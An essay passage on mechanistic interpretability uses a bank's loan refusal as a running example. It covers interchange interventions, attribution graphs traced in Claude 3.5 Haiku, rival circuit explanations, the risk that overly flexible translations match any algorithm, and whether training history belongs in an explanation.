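A bank could use both kinds of test to check whether certain units measure an applicant's debts relative to her income. If that ratio was the reason she was refused, replacing those units' values with values from the network's run on someone with the same debts and twice the income should turn the refusal into an approval. Using values from someone with half her debts and half her income should change nothing. If the units measured only the size of her debts, the first replacement would make no difference, while the second might get her the loan. Editing her application can't separate these possibilities as cleanly, because the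 edit affects every route through the network.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that come out as predicted. If 460 out of 500 do, the bank's explanation fails for 8 per cent of the swaps it tried, and the bank can look at which applicants were involved. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this kind of approximate match as the practical aim for large networks.

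Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the one built by hand. When researchers trained a network on the task with pairs of objects, they couldn't match groups of its units to the two records. They succeeded after rotating the activity of a layer, which means reading weighted mixtures of units instead of individual units. The network did follow the simple model, but it spread each record over many units that also carried other information.

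### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Causal abstraction requires a researcher to guess the algorithm before testing it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 start from the network instead.

A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so examining units one at a time reveals little. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the calculations in certain blocks of the model's units. This network uses 30 million features. Few are active at once, and many have a theme people can name, such as Texas. Substituting these features for the original blocks produces a replacement model.

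The imitation is imperfect. In a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the best replacement for a smaller model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections for the difference and freeze the model's attention, which determines the earlier words it draws information from. The replacement then gives the same output as the original for that prompt, and the direct effects on each feature can be added together.

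An attribution graph is a diagram of those effects. Its points are the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible next words. Each arrow has a number that measures the direct effect of one point on another. A program removes the points that contribute least, and the researchers group similar features by hand.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completed an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In a graph tracing how the model produced this answer, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, while "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. Together these features raise the score for "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses the Texas features.

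The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and added features for California, the model answered Sacramento. With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered Constantinople. These results are good evidence that the model identified the state as a separate step, since a network that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to name the correct capital of another place.

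The graph therefore identifies the internal quantities that led to this answer and shows what would have changed it. The corrections show where the account is incomplete. But the graph covers only one sentence, and it doesn't explain why the model attended to the words it did. The researchers wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published were successes. Even a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to work through, and a loan file may contain thousands.

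Descriptions of features are also rough. Li and colleagues tested descriptions of features in Llama 3.1 8B by having another model use each one to predict how active the feature would be on different words. For the standard descriptions, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was only 0.43, and the best of their trained models reached only 0.46. An engineer who finds a feature labelled "financial hardship" should check what else activates it before telling an applicant that it decided her case.

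### Several accounts that pass the same test

Two accounts of how a network works can both pass the tests and still contradict each other. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and calculated XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for each input being 1 alone.

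The researchers first searched for circuits, parts of the network that give all the right answers on their own. They found 85, and could interpret each as a set of logical steps in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 accounts. They then started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

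The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit accounts rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one account. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn many tasks, so they may have fewer rival accounts than we would expect from these toy networks, but that remains to be shown.

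Running a circuit on its own is a weak test of whether it explains a network's decisions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example that could apply to a loan. Suppose two units, A and B, both switch on when debts are high, and the network refuses anyone for whom either is on. A circuit containing only A matches the network's decision every time, and so does one containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. But if an engineer takes an applicant with low debts and switches on each unit in turn, either one causes a refusal, which only an account that includes both units would predict.

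*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a related result that disabling parts of a network and restoring them can reveal different things. If either of two routes is enough to produce a decision, disabling one changes nothing, so an engineer who only disables routes one at a time will miss both. She can find them by disabling both and then restoring one at a time. If a decision needs two steps in sequence, disabling either step will reveal it. An engineer who doesn't know which arrangement the network has should use both tests.

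Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for the same problem in real but small language models. He started from a demonstration by the company Goodfire, whose researchers removed 18 units from the model Qwen3-32B. The model then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random units had little effect.

Yavuz used questions with a similar intermediate step, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. For each question, he chose 12 units and replaced their activity with their activity from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as Simba. In three models from different companies, the answer then began with the intermediate step for 26 of 32 questions. Replacing the activity of random units never had this effect. With only 12 units, he could test all 4,096 combinations, and the full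 group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, four units were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

The whole group of units reversed the model's preference on 28 questions. On 17 of them, at least two sets of units with no member in common could each reverse it alone. Yavuz judged this from the model's scores for the two answers, and didn't check the separate sets by having the model write out its answer. Still, an engineer who found one of those sets could easily mistake it for the mechanism.

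Another of his experiments shows that removing units can give a false idea of what they represent. He found 12 units in a smaller model whose removal cut its preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while removing random units did almost nothing. Replacing the 12 units' activity with activity from questions about other countries hardly changed the preference, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. Removing them had disturbed something the model always needs, rather than knowledge about particular capitals. A bank that switched off some units and saw a refusal disappear could likewise conclude wrongly that those units held the reason for the refusal. It could catch the mistake by copying in activity from other applicants.

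### Whether there has to be one account

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to stop a network from making a mistake, since either of two sets of units may let her do it. It is less satisfactory for an applicant if one explanation of why she was refused includes her postcode and the other doesn't.

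*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* raises the possibility that different circuits sometimes carry out the same computation, in which case the bank could give the applicant the same reason whichever circuit it found. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analytical choices, such as how to measure a circuit's faithfulness, and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. If a bank filed one of these circuits with a regulator, another competent analyst might have filed one that works differently.

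Researchers can also find different circuits when they use different examples of the same behaviour, even paraphrases. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will stay stable when the examples change slightly. This would help a bank show that its account doesn't depend on which applications its engineers chose, although a stable account could still be one of several possible accounts.

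The bank could also make a weaker claim. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines which claims about a mechanism a limited number of experiments can establish. Finding one circuit of 40 units that produces a behaviour proves that 40 units are enough, but proving that no smaller circuit would do means ruling out every smaller one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable in general. So a bank may be able to prove that a measure of strain was enough to produce a refusal, but it should be much more cautious about claiming that nothing else could have produced it.

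I expect redundancy in networks, since people can also have two sufficient reasons for one decision. If a network has two routes to a refusal, a faithful explanation should include both.

### A translation that can match anything

In causal abstraction, a researcher can translate a network's activity before comparing it with the simple model, as with the rotation that made sense of the pairs of objects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm matches almost any network that does the task.

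The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activity in every layer, so each layer's activity still contains all the information in the input. A complicated enough translation can then recover the input, work out the algorithm's answer, and supply whatever activity makes the network give that answer. This produces a perfect match, but only because the translation itself computes the algorithm's answer.

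Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested records the order of the names and uses it to choose between them. With a flexible translation, the algorithm matched language models with 100 per cent accuracy on interchange interventions, even though the models' weights were still random and they therefore couldn't do the task.

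One reply is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. In the same experiment, rotations came close to a perfect match only when the model had finished training, as one would hope. But this restriction assumes that networks store information in a form that rotations can find. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model in which a step of an algorithm took a more complicated form, although researchers have found such forms in small networks. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for complicated forms is stronger, and point out that even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. They recommend deciding case by case which translations to allow.

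Testing on unfamiliar inputs also helps. The flexible translation did badly when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. A bank could fit its translation on some kinds of applicant and test it on others. It could also repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, as researchers do with heat maps. If "financial strain" appeared there too, the bank would know that its method had produced it.

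### An account too large to grasp

Even a correct account may be too long for anyone to follow. Sarkar compares an explanation to a compressed file that has lost some of the original. People can absorb only so much, so explanations have to leave out more as models grow. He doubts that people will get a satisfactory explanation of every decision made by a model as complex as a brain.

This is a good argument against expecting a complete account of a large network, but nobody needs one to explain a refused loan. The applicant's question limits what is relevant. If she asks why the bank refused her and approved her neighbour, the explanation can leave out everything the network did the same way for both. Sarkar himself mentions that physicists can model the flow of a liquid without following its particles. Their equations leave out nearly everything about the particles and still describe the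 flow accurately.

Rudin's worry about explanations that are simpler than the model applies here, and the answer is to measure what each simplification loses. An engineer might have a graph with 200 points, a simple three-step model that predicts the results of 92 per cent of interventions, and one sentence for the applicant. The simple model can be checked against the graph, and the sentence against the simple model. The sentence would be faithful if the debts it mentions are what changed the strain measure in her case.

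As of 2026, researchers can do this convincingly for short questions with a known intermediate step, and they have begun to test how stable and unique the results are. Some of the audits in *Same behavior, different mechanism* covered models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. None of the experiments described here explains a decision based on a long file, where dozens of facts may each count a little. If Hinton is right that an answer can rest on a great many faint patterns, some decisions may have no short mechanism to find. A bank could then report that, or use a simpler model.

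### Whether the training history belongs in the explanation

Sarkar complains that explaining what a model does without explaining how it came to do it is like explaining a river's course by the motion of its water and ignoring the valley.

The bank can answer the applicant's question without explaining how training produced the network's weights. Those weights were fixed when the network scored her, and training could affect the decision only through them. If the bank knows which quantities led to the refusal and what would have changed it, adding the history of the weights wouldn't make the answer more accurate.

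A loan applicant who asks why a short credit record should count against her at all needs the history of the network's training. If the network had learned from loans with guarantors to treat a bad credit record as a good sign, a mechanistic account would show the pattern but not the guarantors behind it. The weights would look the same if bad records really were a good sign, so only someone who knew where the data came from could tell that the pattern was not a reason to lend.

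The history is therefore more a part of justifying the decision than of explaining what caused it. An engineer also needs it to stop the same fault from returning when she retrains the network. She can investigate the history by intervention too. If she retrains the network without the loans that had guarantors and the odd pattern disappears, she has good evidence that it came from those loans.

That is practical for a bank's own loan records but much harder for a language model trained on a large part of the internet. Sarkar estimates that 1,000 people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to read the training text of GPT-3, a model from 2020. Companies may also withhold or delete such data. A bank that buys a language model to judge applications may therefore be able to learn what the model did with an applicant's file but have no way to find out why it learned to do that.
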